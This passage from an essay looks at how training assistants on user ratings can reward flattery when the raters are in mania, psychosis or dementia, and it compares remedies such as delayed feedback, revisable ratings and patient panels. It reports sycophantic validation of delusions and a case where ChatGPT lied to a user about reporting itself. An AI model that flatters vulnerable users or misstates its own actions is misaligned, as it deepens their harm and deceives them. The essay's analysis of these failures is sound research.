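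Whether a television has 8K resolution is a settled fact, but nobody knows whether the man's business will fail, so a developer that showed him a simulated bankruptcy would be showing him its own opinion of his plan. He might also agree that most businesses fail but insist that his is different, which is the same failure of appreciation that made his first rating unreliable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events will need other forms of simulation.

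An easier option is to ask other people to predict how the advice will turn out. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had expert raters imagine someone following each piece of advice for several months, then rank the advice by its long-term benefit. The raters still had to make predictions, but the assistant wasn't flattering them about their own plans.

Real outcomes would be better evidence. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose asking users who have opted in how things went days or weeks later. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate their models, and would train on them only after checking that they measure something worthwhile. The most ambitious version would compare whole conversations by whether they led to regret or greater clarity. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a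 more automated method, which predicts several kinds of user behaviour at different times after a reply and lets developers reward some and penalise others. But behaviour can be ambiguous too, since a user who returns every day may be getting good help or becoming dependent.

Delayed answers also come from a biased sample. Suppose that 100 people follow an assistant's advice to resign, and 60 of them later regret it. If 10% of those 60 and 30% of the other 40 answer the follow-up, the developer receives 6 negative answers and 12 positive ones. Two-thirds of the answers are positive, even though most of the people regret resigning.

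Waiting to ask for feedback helps least when the user has delusions. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because people may never come back to describe what happened. Most of the users with false beliefs still held them. If the man who believes there are hidden microphones gets a follow-up question a month later, he may say that the assistant saved his life.

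### Letting people revisit their ratings

Someone who recovers from an episode could correct their own feedback. The developer might show all users a few of their old ratings and let them confirm, withdraw or comment on each one. It then wouldn't need to guess who had been ill. No published study appears to have tested this.

Comments might be the most valuable feedback. If the man writes, "I liked this because I hadn't slept and it told me I was a genius," the developer learns much more than from a withdrawn thumbs-up. He might also confirm his complaint about the code, which the developer would have lost by discounting all his ratings.

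A company can't easily remove one rating's influence from a model it has already trained, so it could hold ratings of replies about resigning, large investments and similar decisions for two or three months before using them. Most manic episodes would be over by then, and good advice about resigning doesn't change much in that time. The company would also need a way to match users to their old ratings so they could withdraw them. If it removes user IDs before training, as Anthropic does, it could give each user a private code for this purpose.

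Asking users to review their feedback after they recover doesn't work for people who don't recover, including most people with dementia. Rereading conversations from an episode can also be painful, so the offer should be easy to ignore. A low mood after mania could distort the second opinion too.

Users could also leave instructions in advance. In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues propose that chatbots let users describe how they behave in a crisis and what helps, such as more reality checks or a nudge to call a particular friend. A user could add that the company should set aside any ratings they give after two nights without sleep. Such an instruction resembles a self-binding directive. The company would have to watch for signs of illness, but it would do so at the user's request.

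Anderson and colleagues suggest a related choice between a "concierge" that does what the user asks, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, and a "coach" that challenges them. Users could override the coach or switch modes at any time. That protects their freedom, but the man could then turn the coach off at two in the morning, which is when he had wanted it on.

### Praise, complaints and true stories that sound paranoid

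If the main danger is that assistants learn to flatter, a developer might give less weight to praise than to complaints. A thumbs-up often means only that a reply was pleasant, whereas a complaint may describe something that went wrong. The rule would apply to everyone, and the developer wouldn't need to infer anything about a user's health.

Using only complaints would discard most of the data, since about four-fifths of the ratings on Claude were thumbs-up. Complaints may also be harder to use automatically. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta improved its chatbot characters using models trained to predict users' reactions, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. Meta kept only the predictions of a thumbs-up and of whether the user would continue the conversation, because these performed most consistently. Meta was trying to increase engagement, so this doesn't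 show that complaints are a poor guide to harm.

A bigger problem is that complaints can also train the assistant to flatter. The man gave a thumbs-up to praise for his plan and a thumbs-down to advice about sleep, and both ratings push the assistant away from caution. A developer that ignored the thumbs-up but fully counted the thumbs-down would correct only half of the error.

Paranoid complaints are also hard to tell from justified ones, because AI companies do some things that sound like delusions. A user might complain that strangers are reading their conversations, and OpenAI has hired contractors to do that. Another might insist that the assistant became somebody else halfway through a chat, and OpenAI has moved sensitive conversations from one model to another. A third might be frightened that the assistant remembers something from a different conversation, which its safety notes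 make possible. Brooks was right when he said that ChatGPT had lied to him about reporting itself.

A person with psychosis could make any of these complaints and be right. They could also be right about what happened but wrong about why, for example by noticing the change of model and concluding that the government has taken over the chat. Staff can't tell which parts are true from the tone of a message, but they can often check the claim against the company's records without judging the person who made it. Those records show which model wrote each reply and may show whether a contractor opened the conversation.

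An angry thumbs-down may also be about how a safeguard worked. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which people who used chatbots for mental health support felt shocked and rejected when a safety mechanism interrupted the conversation, particularly if they couldn't see why a topic was off limits. Some then looked for ways around it. A developer who treated all such complaints as anger from people who needed restraining would miss that a sentence of explanation might have helped.

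A reasonable rule is that a serious complaint should always lead to a review but not automatically change the model. Pendse and colleagues propose a reporting centre where a dedicated team would find out what went wrong and tell the user. They compare it with health insurance, where patients can appeal a decision and then ask for an independent review. However, a company with 900 million weekly users would need a large, expensive team, and the reviewers may be as quick as anyone to dismiss a strange-sounding message.

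### Leaving approval out of sensitive conversations

A developer could also stop training on anyone's ratings of conversations about certain subjects, such as surveillance, suicide or an irreversible decision about money, and keep using ratings of conversations about recipes and code. Anderson and colleagues similarly think immediate preference is a reasonable goal for coding and summaries but not for advice about how to live.

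A developer could leave out ratings from the riskiest subjects and still have plenty, because risky conversations are concentrated in a few subjects. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or society. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

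However, conversations can become delusional gradually. Pendse and colleagues cite a review of psychosis cases in which people first asked a chatbot for everyday help and later turned to personal or philosophical questions. Brooks started with a question about pi. A filter that flagged only talk of surveillance or mental illness would have kept his early ratings, including any he gave while ChatGPT was persuading him that he was a genius.

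Leaving out ratings also doesn't teach the assistant what to do instead, because the reward model still scores the affected replies using what it learned from other feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training increases sycophancy when flattering replies are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly. If people reward agreement in ordinary chats, the assistant may carry that habit into a conversation about hidden microphones. Paid annotators' approval can have the same effect, so the developer would have to replace that too. Another reason not to rely on a filter alone is that Williams and colleagues' attempt to screen out bad replies sometimes led to subtler harm.

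Meta took a less drastic approach, using predicted thumbs-up to help pick good examples from several candidate replies. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how best to use such signals in reinforcement learning as an open question. Meta also compared the style of chosen and rejected replies, counting emojis and stock phrases, to catch superficial habits that helped replies get chosen. A developer could likewise check whether chosen replies call users brilliant more often than rejected ones do.

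This approach disadvantages people who mostly use assistants for sensitive conversations. They would have no influence on the replies that matter most to them, even if nobody had singled them out. The developer would need some other way to hear from them.

### Asking people who have been ill

People who have had psychosis or mania, or who are living with dementia, could help write the standards. They know things clinicians may not, such as which kinds of reassurance sounded like confirmation of a delusion. They could also help settle questions on which clinicians disagree. For example, OpenAI's model reply contradicts the user's belief, which Reese and colleagues' criteria forbid. People who have recovered from such beliefs could describe what it was like to hear each kind of reply.

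Researchers already know how to consult people with mental health disorders. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) interviewed them about using AI chatbots. Participants could skip questions or stop at any time and still receive part of their payment, and the interviewers told them where to get help if they became distressed. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) calls for a Delphi process on AI-related psychosis that would include psychiatrists, AI researchers and people with lived experience. Participants in such a process answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. OpenAI's description of its 2025 work credits clinicians but doesn't mention a panel of patients.

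In Coyne's terms, an advisory panel would provide evidence, so the developer should choose the people who know most about the problem but would remain free to disagree with them. A panel with authority would have to be representative, and its decisions would have to bind the developer. If a company invites six articulate people to a workshop and then does as it likes, they have no authority and little reason to come back.

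Many people would need support to take part. Someone with dementia might compare two short replies on paper while a helper reads them aloud, then repeat the comparison on another day to see whether the answer is stable. A person with psychosis might prefer to bring a friend or answer in writing. Helpers can influence the answer, as Scholten and Gather warned about supported decision-making. The researchers should therefore record what the helper did and, where possible, repeat some questions with a different helper.

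Panels will tend to attract people who have recovered and regret what happened. Those who still believe in their discovery, or who found an assistant's agreement comforting, are less likely to volunteer. Members may also disagree as much as the three psychiatrists did. Nobody appears to have tested whether an assistant trained on such a panel's standards treats people who are ill any better.

### How the options compare

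Developers can combine these methods. For example, a panel could help write the standard for replies, and delayed ratings could test whether that standard worked. The table compares each method, used alone, with discounting ratings because of the rater's condition.

| Method | Does it need a health inference? | Does it correct healthy users' taste for flattery? | Does it keep the group's voice? | Has anyone tested it? |
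|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount by the person's condition | Yes | No | It weakens it | Not with raters known to be impaired |
| Judge the reply | Sometimes, to recognise a delusion | Yes, if the standard covers flattery | Only if the group helps write the standard | Yes, by OpenAI, but not for users' later welfare |
| Ask later | No | Partly, when people learn the outcome | Yes, for those who answer | Yes, by Liang and colleagues, in shopping and similar tasks |
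| Let people revisit ratings | No, if everyone gets the offer | Partly, if people change their minds | Yes, for those who recover | No |
| Count complaints more than praise | No | Partly, since some complaints reward flattery | Yes, mainly through complaints | Not for this purpose |
| Leave approval out of sensitive conversations | No, only the subject | Partly, since habits carry over from other chats | No | Not directly |
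| Recruit people with lived experience | No, members volunteer | Yes, if their standard covers flattery | Yes | Not in training an assistant |
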